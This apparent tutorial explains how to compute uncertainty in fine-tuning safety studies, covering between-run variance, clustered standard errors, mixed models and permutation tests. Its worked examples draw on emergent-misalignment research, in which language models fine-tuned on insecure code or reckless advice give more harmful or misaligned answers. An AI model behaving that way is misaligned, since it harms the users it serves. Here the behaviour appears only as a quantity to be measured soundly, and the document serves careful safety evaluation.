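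Each fine-tuning condition needs more than one run, even though the runs, unlike two halves of a field, start out identical. Hurlbert's condition for relying on one unit per treatment is that the units are identical before the treatment and stay identical afterwards except for the treatment's effect. Fine-tuning from one base model meets the first requirement but not the second, since two runs of the same recipe end up with different harmful-response rates.

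Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, looked back on the paper and listed three common forms of the error. All of them can occur in fine-tuning studies:

- Simple pseudo-replication means taking many samples from one unit per treatment. A researcher trains one model per condition and tests the difference on thousands of answers.
- Temporal pseudo-replication means measuring one unit repeatedly over time and counting each measurement as a new unit. A researcher saves ten checkpoints of one run and analyses them as ten models.
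- Sacrificial pseudo-replication means having several units per treatment but ignoring them in the analysis. A researcher trains three models per condition and pools all their answers.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, show how to avoid the temporal form. They withheld the training signal for certain skills, such as responding to check in chess, and restored it at various points in training. One of their analyses uses 312 continued runs that branch off from only 27 original ones. They treat continuations of the same original run as repeated measurements of it, and give each original run its own random effect in their statistical model.

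Separate runs can also fail to be independent if they share some other disturbance. Hurlbert imagines a row of plankton tanks on a bench, with the pesticide DDT only in the tanks at one end. Someone leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde near the untreated end, so DDT appears to help the plankton. In a fine-tuning study, a researcher might have a judge model score all of condition A's answers one week and all of condition B's the next, while the company that provides the model updates it in between. The researcher could address this by sending the answers to the judge in random order, but not by adding training runs.

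Schank and Koehnle argue in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* that the concept of pseudoreplication became a doctrine for accepting or rejecting papers with very little critical analysis. A rule that every study needs many training runs would be wrong, because claims about a specific checkpoint, or claims that an effect can occur, don't need them. But the objection doesn't eliminate the false positives in the beetle example, which follow from simple arithmetic.

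In 1984, Hurlbert accepted a single unit per treatment when replication was very expensive or the expected effect was very large, and objected only to significance tests that made the result look more rigorous than it was. In a 2004 reply to Oksanen, Hurlbert added that some experiments without replicated treatments still allow valid tests. A team training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters may be able to afford only one run per recipe. The team can then publish the two rates and describe them as the results of two models.

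### How one run per condition inflates false positives

The size of the problem is easy to calculate for a fine-tuning study. Suppose a researcher trains one model under each of two conditions and collects n independent answers from each model, using a different prompt for each answer. Both conditions have the same true harmful-response rate, p, and the same between-run standard deviation, σ.

Each model's observed rate differs from its recipe's mean for two reasons: the run effect, with variance σ², and the response noise, with a variance of about p(1 − p)/n. The difference between two models has twice the variance of one, so its true standard error is

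$$SE_{\text{true}} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \sigma^2\right)}$$

The usual test for two proportions leaves out σ²:

$$SE_{\text{naive}} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a study compares two conditions with one model each, a rate of about 20%, 1,000 answers per model and a between-run standard deviation of 3 points. If the calculation includes only sampling variation in the answers, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.16/1,000), or 1.8 points. Adding the variation between runs raises it to √(2 × (0.00016 + 0.0009)), or 4.6 points.

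Under the naive test, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 1.79 = 3.5 points. But differences between two equally safe recipes have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so 3.5 points is only 0.76 standard deviations from zero. If the differences are normally distributed, about 45% of them will exceed 3.5 points in one direction or the other, so the test's false-positive rate is about 45% rather than the nominal 5%.

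| Answers per model | Naive standard error | True standard error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 points | 7.1 points | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 4.6 points | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 4.3 points | 80% |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 4.2 points | 93% |

More prompts make the error worse because they shrink the naive standard error towards zero, while the true one levels off at √2 × 3, or 4.2 points. With 10,000 answers, the cut-off for significance falls to 1.1 points, and two runs of the same recipe usually differ by more than that.

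With these numbers, 1,000 answers from one model give an estimate of the recipe's rate about as precise as one answer from each of 151 separately trained models would. Even infinitely many answers from one model would give an estimate only as precise as one answer from each of 178 models.

With 1,000 answers per model, the false-positive rate rises from about 12% when the between-run standard deviation is 1 point to 63% when it is 5 points. Published safety studies suggest that the standard deviation is roughly in this range.

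If the researcher knew that the standard deviation was 3 points, the correct test would require a difference of about 9 points. But one run per condition provides no information about the standard deviation. The researcher has to either borrow an estimate from earlier runs of similar recipes, which adds uncertainty, or train more models.

In an example from outside safety, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026, *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*) fine-tuned models that search for equivalent math problems, with eight seeds per recipe, and tested them on 15,000 queries. On the hardest version of the test, models from one recipe ranked the right document first for 9.4% of queries on average, and models from another for 10.3%. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.61 and 1.15 points, so the difference between one model from each recipe has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.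 The naive standard error, calculated from the queries alone, is only about 0.3 points. If the scores are normally distributed, a team that trained one model per recipe would see the recipes ranked in the opposite order about one time in four. Habibullah and colleagues resample both the queries and the seeds, and their 95% interval for the difference, from −1.85 to 0.10 points, includes zero.

### Pooling the answers in the invented study

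The invented study has three runs per condition, but pooling the answers loses the benefit of having several runs. The pooled test compares 510 harmful answers out of 3,000 with 720 out of 3,000. The overall rate is 20.5%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.205 × 0.795 × 2/3,000), or 1.04 percentage points. Dividing the 7-point difference by this gives z = 6.7, with a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion.

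That p-value is inappropriate because the 6,000 answers were not drawn independently. They came from six models, and the rates of models with the same recipe have a standard deviation of 3 points. The simplest remedy, which Hurlbert recommends, is to reduce each experimental unit to a single number, in this case each model's rate. The standard error calculated from the six rates is √(3²/3 + 3²/3), or 2.4 points, so the difference is 2.9 standard errors instead of 6.7. The threshold for significance is also higher than 1.96, because a standard error estimated from so few runs is itself uncertain.

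Training three models per condition does not protect against false positives if the analysis pools their answers. If the two conditions were equally safe and the true between-run standard deviation were 3 points, pooling 1,000 answers from each of the six models would give a false positive about 44% of the time, almost the same as with one model per condition. The extra runs bring each condition's mean closer to its true value, but pooling their answers shrinks the difference needed for significance by the same proportion.

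### Two seeds for each of twelve models

In May 2026, Schreiber and Goldstein published the broadest test so far of how reliably emergent misalignment appears. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and on insecure code, and planned two training seeds for each. Every trained model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, giving 720 responses per model. A judge scored each response from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned.

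For each model and seed, they subtracted the insecure model's average score from the secure model's, so a positive difference means insecure code did more damage. They then tested the difference with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, and treated each response as an independent sample.

| Model | Difference, seed 100 | Difference, seed 200 | Significant misalignment |
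|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < .001) | +4.42 (p < .001) | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < .001) | +1.21 (p < .001) | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = .051) | +2.06 (p < .001) | One seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = .205) | +2.29 (p = .010) | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = .192) | +1.00 (p < .001) | One seed |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = .057) | −0.37 (p = .038) | Neither |
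| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.22 (p = .287) | +0.18 (p = .387) | Neither |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | +0.29 (p = .289) | +0.24 (p = .376) | Neither |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −0.28 (p = .274) | +0.28 (p = .265) | Neither |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.11 (p = .732) | +0.35 (p = .299) | Neither |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.46 (p = .151) | −0.48 (p = .653) | Neither |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.07 (p = .853) | Missing | Unclear |

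Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on insecure code seemed to make it worse with seed 100, an effect that just missed significance, but seemed to make it significantly better with seed 200.

The published p-values can be used to check whether response noise could explain the reversal. A two-sided p-value of .057 corresponds to a difference of 1.90 standard errors, so the standard error for seed 100 is 0.33/1.90 = 0.17. For seed 200, a p-value of .038 corresponds to 2.07 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.37/2.07 = 0.18. The two results differ by 0.70, with a standard error of √(0.17² + 0.18²) = 0.25. That is a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which has a p-value of about .005. For this model, the seeds differ by more than response noise would normally produce.

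But this is the most striking of the eleven models with two seeds, and response noise alone would produce at least one such gap among eleven models about 5% of the time. Seven of the models have exact p-values for both seeds, and a combined test of their gaps gives a p-value of about .12. So the table alone is only suggestive evidence of variation between runs. The main evidence for expecting such variation comes from studies that trained more seeds, including that of Fraser and colleagues.

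Schreiber and Goldstein also corrected for having run 23 tests. They report that the number of significant results fell from 7 to 6 and that the same two models remained significant on both seeds. The correction accounts for the number of tests, but in each test they still counted 720 responses from one trained model as 720 independent observations.

The second seed offers better protection. Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment consistent only if it is significant on both seeds. In the earlier example, with 1,000 answers per model and a between-run standard deviation of 3 points, the 45% false positive rate splits evenly between the two directions, so each seed has about a 22% chance of wrongly showing that the treatment is harmful. Both seeds will do so about 5% of the time, which happens to match the usual standard. But this protection weakens as the evaluation gets larger.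 The figure rises to 16% with 10,000 answers per model and approaches 25% with unlimited answers, because each seed's chance of wrongly showing harm approaches 50%.

The rule can also separate models that have similar results. Llama-3.1-70B missed the consistent group because its p-value on one seed was .051, just above the .05 cutoff. Its average difference was 1.53, larger than the 1.12 of Qwen3-235B, which qualified. One of the paper's main conclusions is that consistent emergent misalignment occurs only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, but a tiny change in one of Llama-3.1-70B's scores would have broken that pattern.

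A direct run-level analysis treats each seed's difference as one observation. With two observations, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the average. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the interval runs from −4.9 to 12.4, and its upper end is larger than any difference possible on a 10-point scale. For Qwen3-235B, it runs from −0.1 to 2.3. Both intervals include zero, and DeepSeek-V3.1 has the wider interval despite having by far the larger effect. Two seeds are too few to draw conclusions about a single model from this analysis.

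So the two-seed rule works reasonably well as a screen for twelve models. The evidence for DeepSeek-V3.1 is strong even without a formal test, since both of its differences are more than twice as large as the biggest gap between seeds for any model in the table. The effect for Qwen3-235B is less certain, because at about 1 point it is no larger than the gaps between seeds for some other models. "Two of twelve" is also an unreliable estimate of how common the effect is, especially as one of the twelve had no second seed and could not have qualified. A good next step would be to train five or more seeds for the few models near the borderline.

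Results from many base models can support a broader claim even when each model has few runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became significantly misaligned. If the advice had no effect and each model were equally likely to come out better or worse than its comparison model, the chance of all 12 coming out worse would be 1 in 4,096. The sample in this calculation is the 12 models, so the number of responses from each model doesn't affect it. The result is less surprising given that the safety prompts are about harm and human welfare, which the medical data directly concerned.

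## Calculating standard errors for grouped prompts and repeated responses

When a researcher is estimating the safety of a single trained model from one answer per prompt, the simple formula √(p(1 − p)/n) covers the uncertainty from both the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers. With ten answers per prompt, the formula gives a standard error that is too small because it treats ten answers to the same prompt as if they came from ten different prompts.

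### The design effect

Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so if a model has answered a prompt harmfully nine times out of nine, a tenth answer adds little information. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of total variance that lies between prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same chance of a harmful answer, and 1 if the answers to each prompt are either all harmful or all harmless.

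With K answers to each prompt, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (K - 1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of answers by D gives the effective sample size, and multiplying the simple standard error by √D corrects it.

In the invented study, the third harmless-data model gave 10 answers to each of 100 prompts, and 20% of them were harmful. If the intraclass correlation is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6, so the 1,000 answers are as informative as about 217 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.3 to 2.7 points, and the 95% interval widens from 17.5–22.5% to 14.7–25.3%.

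The same 1,000 answers would be worth more if they came from more prompts:

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Effective sample size | Standard error at a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 500 | 2 | 714 | 1.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 385 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 217 | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 20 | 116 | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 25 | 8.1 points |

The value of 0.4 for ρ is an assumption, and a real study should estimate it from its own repeated answers. It can subtract the response noise in the prompt averages from their variance to get the variance between prompts, then divide that by the total variance of single answers to get ρ. Question sets with the same average score can have very different values of ρ. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on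 each question but varied more from one question to another, while the reverse was true on questions about logical fallacies. Repeated answers therefore add less information on the table questions.

### Clustered standard errors

The main source for applying these methods to language models is the November 2024 paper by Miller, a researcher at Anthropic. Miller borrows the clustered standard error from the social sciences. It works for groups of unequal size and needs no separate estimate of ρ:

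$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d\,d'}$$

Here SE is the simple standard error and n is the number of answers. The sum runs over all pairs of answers in the same group, and d and d′ are the pair's two scores minus the overall average. Pairs with both scores on the same side of the average increase the standard error, and pairs with scores on opposite sides reduce it.

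For example, suppose four prompts have two answers each, scored 1 and 1, 0 and 0, 0 and 0, and 1 and 0. The average is 37.5% and the simple standard error is 18.3 points. To account for grouping, we multiply the two answers' deviations from the average within each prompt. The products are 0.39, 0.14, 0.14 and −0.23, which sum to 0.44. Doubling this sum, dividing by 8² and adding the result to the square of the simple standard error gives the new variance, which corresponds to a standard error of 21.7 points.

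The correction can be large on real benchmarks. Miller tested Anthropic models on DROP, which has several questions about each passage, and found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the simple standard error of 0.44. On MGSM, which has the same maths questions in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.62 and the simple one 0.86, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only about 10%.

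In a safety study, a group should normally contain a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them. Whether to group by topic depends on which harms the study is meant to cover. If SORRY-Bench's 44 categories are the complete list of harms the researcher cares about, they don't need to be treated as groups. If they represent a wider range of harms that nobody has written requests for, each category is a group, and the sample size for that broader claim is 44.

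### Choosing the number of answers per prompt

When every prompt has the same number of answers, K, a simpler calculation gives practically the same standard error. It averages the K answers to each prompt and treats each average as a single observation. Collecting more answers per prompt makes these averages more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between prompts.

Miller calculates how much repeated answers help when prompts' chances of a given result are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers cut the variance of the overall rate by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths. Unlimited answers would cut it by only two-thirds. Miller advises stopping once the response noise divided by K, the number of answers per prompt, is small compared with the variance between prompts.

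Messing reached a similar conclusion by comparing ways to use a fixed number of model calls on MMLU. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as first adding more questions and then, when those ran out, adding new wordings of the instructions.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove response noise without repeated sampling, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model answers each prompt with a single word, either harmful or harmless. A prompt with a 40% chance of the harmful word at temperature 1 never produces it at temperature 0, and a prompt with a 60% chance always does. In Miller's example, where these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this rounding triples the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4. With 100 prompts, the standard error at temperature 0 is 5.0 points, the same as for one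 answer per prompt at temperature 1. Averaging many answers per prompt at temperature 1 would reduce it to 2.9 points.

The rounding can also bias the rate. If each prompt had at most a 40% chance of a harmful response, and the average chance was 20%, the model would respond harmfully 20% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. Longer answers don't follow this rule exactly, but a safety test at temperature 0 can still miss harmful behaviour that users would see regularly at the normal setting.

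### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, some prompts draw out more harm from both. Subtracting one model's rate from the other's on each prompt removes this shared part. Miller gives the standard error of the average difference as

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r}$$

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. Pairing costs nothing, since the researcher already has the data.

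This example compares the second model from each condition of the invented study, with rates of 17% and 24%. We assume an intraclass correlation of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.6 between the two models' prompt averages.

| Calculation | Standard error of the 7-point difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 answers independent | 1.8 points | 3.9 |
| Grouped by prompt, not paired | 3.9 points | 1.8 |
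| Grouped by prompt and paired | 2.5 points | 2.9 |

The first calculation overstates the evidence, and the second discards some of it. The third gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 12 points for the difference between these two models on prompts of this kind.

Miller's example understates the benefit of pairing. For evenly spread scores with no response noise and a correlation of 0.5, Miller calculates that pairing reduces the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives 1/12, a reduction of half. The same error affects Miller's estimate that an evaluation needs 969 questions to have 80% power to detect a 3-point difference. The corrected number is about 727.

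Repeated answers also help more in a paired comparison than in estimating a single rate, because pairing removes much of the variance between prompts and leaves the response noise, which repeated answers reduce. With the numbers above, going from 1 answer per prompt to 10 reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.8 to 2.5 points, while the standard error for a single model with a 20% rate falls only from 4.0 to 2.7.

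All of Miller's formulas treat the models as fixed, so their results apply only to the checkpoints tested. The invented study's first and third harmless-data models came from the same recipe and have rates of 14% and 20%. Chang and colleagues found that models differing only in fine-tuning seed tend to fail on the same prompts, so a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' prompt averages is plausible. With that correlation, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 1.6 points and a p-value of about 0.0003. It is correct to conclude that one model is less safe than the other, but the recipe can't explain the difference because both models share it.

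### Prompts as a sample of language

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) traces it to Herbert Clark, who in 1973 called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers commit this fallacy when they treat the particular words or sentences in an experiment as the only ones that matter, then draw conclusions about language in general.

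Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they read the nouns faster. Adding more people makes it more certain that these 20 nouns are easier than these 20 verbs. But the nouns may be shorter or more familiar, and a researcher who picked 40 other words might find the opposite. A claim about nouns and verbs in general has to allow for the choice of words as well as the choice of people.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this kind. They found that tests that allowed for only one of the two choices could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended. But the corrected tests were very conservative when the words hardly differed from each other.

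The problem is usually milder when comparing fine-tuning conditions. A comparison of nouns and verbs uses different words for each, whereas both fine-tuning conditions are normally tested on the same safety prompts, so the effect of a prompt that draws out harm from every model cancels out. The condition-by-prompt effect remains. If fine-tuning on bad career advice increases harm mostly on questions about money, the measured difference depends on how many such questions the researcher included.

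A benchmark may be the whole population of interest. A company might have a list of 100 requests that its model must refuse, and no interest in other requests. In that case, only the response noise matters, and the standard error for the model with a 20% rate is about 1.0 points, compared with 2.7 for prompts in general. The simple formula gives 1.3 points, which is too large for the fixed list and too small for prompts in general. NIST also finds that simple intervals, computed across the questions, are too wide when the target is accuracy on the benchmark itself.

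Most papers make the wider claim, since few readers care about 100 particular sentences. But even the larger standard error covers only new prompts of the same kind, and researchers usually write or select safety prompts rather than draw them at random. No calculation on Betley and colleagues' eight selected questions could have predicted the much lower misalignment rate on their broader set.

### Mixed-effects models

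A mixed-effects model estimates the difference between conditions and the variation between prompts together. It treats the condition as a fixed effect, because the researcher wants to know about these particular fine-tuning recipes, and the prompt as a random effect, because the prompts are a sample from a larger set. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of human reasoning, explains that classical methods could handle only one random factor at a time, usually the participants. Psychologists therefore analyzed participants and items separately, but newer mixed models can handle both at once. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends mixed models over separate analyses, with a logistic version for yes/no outcomes such as errors.

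The researcher has to decide what can vary by prompt. A random intercept lets prompts differ in how much harm they elicit overall. A random slope also lets the difference between models or conditions vary by prompt (the condition-by-prompt effect). *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses only a random intercept for each prompt in its analysis of safety benchmarks. *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark of ethical decisions in simulated mass-casualty events, asks each model every question nine times and includes random slopes for each model on each question.

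Leaving out the random slopes can make a comparison look too precise. For the models with rates of 17% and 24%, a linear model with only random intercepts would give a standard error of about 1.5 points, because it treats the true difference as the same on every prompt. The paired calculation gives 2.5 points. But random slopes make a model harder to fit, and with a few dozen prompts the software may not find a stable answer. The paired calculation is a good check and is often sufficient.

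### The GSM-Symbolic reanalysis

Długosz and colleagues used a mixed model to re-examine a well-known claim about mathematical reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues had turned 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. They reported that 25 language models consistently did worse on the 5,000 variants than on the 100 originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

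An original problem and its 50 variants share a template, so their results are not independent. Długosz and colleagues re-ran 20 of the open models and fitted a logistic mixed model to each one's answers, with a random intercept for each template. They then repeated the fit on 2,000 bootstrap resamples, drawing whole templates rather than single questions. This also accounts for differences between templates in the effect of the new wording, which the random intercept alone doesn't. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change when tested individually.

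The result depended partly on the software. The first round of single fits, which used the standard normal approximation, gave significant results for two more models, but one of those fits had broken down. Długosz and colleagues switched to the bootstrap after several fits failed to converge and reviewers asked for further checks.

The other 12 results are weak evidence that those models were unaffected, because each test had only 100 original problems for comparison. The declines across 25 models are also not 25 separate confirmations, because every model answered the same originals. If those problems happened to be easier in some way, all the models would look worse on the variants. Długosz and colleagues found such a difference, with systematically larger numbers in the variants. After they adjusted for number size, the declines were no longer significant for four of the eight models.

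A safety benchmark built by paraphrasing 100 harmful requests has the same structure. Fifty paraphrases of each would give 5,000 prompts but only 100 groups.

### Unit counts and retraining noise in a fine-tuning study

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Mohammed Nadaf, July 2026) uses the prompt cluster as its unit of analysis for fine-tuned models. A cluster is a prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers drawn from it. Nadaf strips the suffix that marks repeats of the same question, which reduces 195 rows to 75 clusters. The largest reduction is from 5,200 answers to 8 questions, with 650 answers to each.

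The choice of unit affects whether one of Nadaf's own results is statistically significant. One experiment restricted the directions in which the weights could move during fine-tuning. When each row counted separately, the restriction lowered a measure of misalignment by 0.541, with a one-sided p-value of 0.033. When the rows were counted by cluster, the estimated reduction was larger, at 0.647, but the p-value rose to 0.052. The strength of the evidence is much the same in both analyses, but only the first p-value is below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

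Nadaf computes intervals by resampling whole clusters. Resampling prompts does not capture the variation between training runs, which also affects differences between two trained models' scores. For these differences, Nadaf estimates the variance between seeds from the recipes with more than one run and adds it to the variance from the prompts. Nadaf applies the same estimate to recipes with a single run, assuming that they are equally stable.

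The extra term was small in this study, which measured how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability, in nats, of a fixed set of misaligned answers. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.2 nats, while the main difference was 12.6 nats, with an interval from 9.3 to 16.0. Most of the uncertainty came from the prompts. But the estimate of the seed variance is based on only a few runs per recipe, and this kind of score may vary less between seeds than a harmful-response rate.

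The added term matters more in the invented study. The paired standard error for the models with rates of 17% and 24% was 2.5 points. If the two models are used to compare their training recipes, each adds a between-run standard deviation of about 3 points, and the standard error becomes √(2.5² + 3² + 3²), or 4.9 points. The 7-point difference is then 1.4 standard errors instead of 2.9.

### Small prompt sets and rates near zero

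*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and that some papers test on subsets of 40 or 50. If a model complies with 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its compliance rate on similar requests runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Even this interval is optimistic, Beyer and colleagues note, because it assumes that the model always gives the same answer to a given request and that real requests resemble the benchmark.

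The calculation becomes unreliable with very few prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o test had eight questions, so the sample size for a claim about questions in general is eight. The 95% interval should therefore extend 2.36 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. The clustered formula also tends to underestimate the standard error when there are few groups, by about 7% with eight.

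Rates near zero, which are common in safety work, cause a different problem. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts, the simple standard error is zero, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. If 2 of 100 answers are harmful, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, although a negative rate is impossible. If a model with a true rate of 1% is tested on 100 unrelated prompts, the 95% interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such tests find no harmful answers.

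The Wilson interval is a better choice. For an observed rate p from n independent answers, with z = 1.96, its limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Harmful answers out of 100 | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 20 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 13.3% to 28.9% |

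Beyer and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method that is usually a little wider. Chandrahas (2026) provides Python code for both in *evalci*, along with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. Chandrahas warns that the two formulas assume independent answers.

With repeated answers, n should therefore be the effective sample size or, more cautiously, the number of prompts. For one set of results where the individual judgements were not saved, Nadaf sets n to the 52 prompts instead of the 670 answers. For a misalignment rate of 26.9%, this gives an interval of about 17% to 40%, compared with 24% to 30% if all 670 answers counted separately.

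The bootstrap can't measure uncertainty when the count is zero, because resampling zeros only produces zeros. In Nadaf's main experiment, removing a set of directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%. The bootstrap interval for the reduction runs from 100% to 100%, which Nadaf describes as degenerate. A Wilson interval that counts each of the 83 prompt clusters as one observation puts the remaining rate between 0% and 4.4%. The upper limit is still far below 27.7%, but the model could still give misaligned answers to a few prompts in a hundred.

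## Testing a difference with few training runs and planning how many to train

A sound test of the two recipes in the invented study needs just one number from each of the six models, its harmful-response rate.

### A t-test on six rates

The harmless-data models have rates of 14%, 17% and 20%, and the bad-advice models have rates of 21%, 24% and 27%. Dividing the 7-point difference in means by its run-level standard error of 2.45 points gives t = 2.86.

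The threshold for significance rises further above 1.96 standard errors as the degrees of freedom fall. Each condition here contributes its number of runs minus one, so there are 2 + 2 = 4 degrees of freedom and the threshold is 2.78 standard errors. The result just passes it, with a p-value of 0.046 and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 13.8 points.

This is weak evidence that bad advice makes models less safe. If the third harmless-data model had scored 21% instead of 20%, the p-value would have been 0.067. That is a change of ten answers in 1,000, which response noise alone could easily produce.

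The test assumes that the runs are independent and that their rates are normally distributed. The standard version also assumes that both recipes are equally variable. Welch's version drops that assumption and gives the same result here because the two standard deviations are equal. If one recipe were much more variable, Welch's degrees of freedom could fall to nearly 2, where the threshold is 4.30 standard errors.

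In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a run-level test for safety classifiers, which label requests and responses as harmful or not. They trained three runs at each of three model sizes, reduced each run to one score, and compared the three scores at each size with an existing classifier's score. At the smallest size, their method was 1.21 points better, with a p-value of 0.006. The test treats the existing classifier's score as fixed, which is right for a claim that further training improved that particular classifier. A claim that one training method beats another would also have to account for chance variation in the existing classifier's training. If its score varied between runs as much as the new scores did, the p-value would be about 0.025.

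### The permutation test and its lowest possible p-value

A permutation test doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the two recipes produced the same distribution of rates, all 20 ways of splitting the six rates into two groups of three would be equally likely. Only the actual split and the same split with the recipes swapped give a difference of at least 7 points in either direction, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

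The two tests disagree because the t-test uses the size of the gap between conditions relative to the spread within each, and relies on the normal distribution to calculate how rare such a gap is. The permutation test compares the gap only with those produced by other ways of splitting the six rates into two groups of three. All three bad-advice rates are higher than all three harmless-data rates, so no other split gives a larger gap. If the bad-advice models had scored 71%, 74% and 77%, the permutation test would still give 0.10, but the t-test would give 0.00002.

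Three runs are too few to check that assumption, and it sometimes fails badly. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning with rewards assigned by coin flip. Eight runs started from the same checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B, which scored 13.5% on arithmetic problems. Four runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four averaged about 10%. If a researcher trained only three runs with such a recipe, all three would land in the same group about a quarter of the time, making the recipe look far more stable than it is.

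The t-test is a reasonable main analysis when harmful-response rates are well away from 0% and 100% and the runs show no sign of splitting into groups. A researcher who uses a permutation test instead needs enough runs for the test to be able to reach significance.

| Runs per condition | Lowest two-sided p-value, unpaired runs | Lowest two-sided p-value, paired runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
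| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

The paired column is for a sign-flip test. The test takes the difference within each pair, computes the total under every possible combination of signs, and counts how many totals are at least as extreme as the observed one. Mao and colleagues used this test with training seeds as the unit. It requires that, if there is no effect, a difference of any given size is as likely to be positive as negative, which is a stronger condition than equal means.

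A p-value can reveal little when there are few pairs, so the high p-values in these results are not a reason to doubt the effects. When training rewarded correct answers, four runs from an early checkpoint all ended at 2% accuracy or less, and four from a late checkpoint ended between 61.5% and 90.5%. The average gap was 81 points, but the p-value was 0.125, the lowest possible with four pairs. Another comparison had two pairs, a gap of 99.5 points and a p-value of 0.5.

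The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common alternative, has the same lower limits on its p-value for paired runs. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) reports the test only for completeness, because with three seeds the p-value can't go below 0.25 however large the effect. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (Naseer, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired t-test for its five seeds for the same reason.

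The smallest possible p-value can be lower for a one-sided test. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, a 2026 study of driving agents in a simulator, predicted the direction of each effect before testing, so it could reach 0.05 with three runs against three and 0.018 with five against three. Six of its eight comparisons gave the smallest possible p-value, which shows that the two groups did not overlap but not how far apart they were. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), which tests agents on the same task, trained extra runs of some methods specifically to lower the smallest possible p-value from 0.05 to 0.018. This is legitimate if the researcher fixes the number of extra runs before seeing the results.

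### When pairing by seed helps

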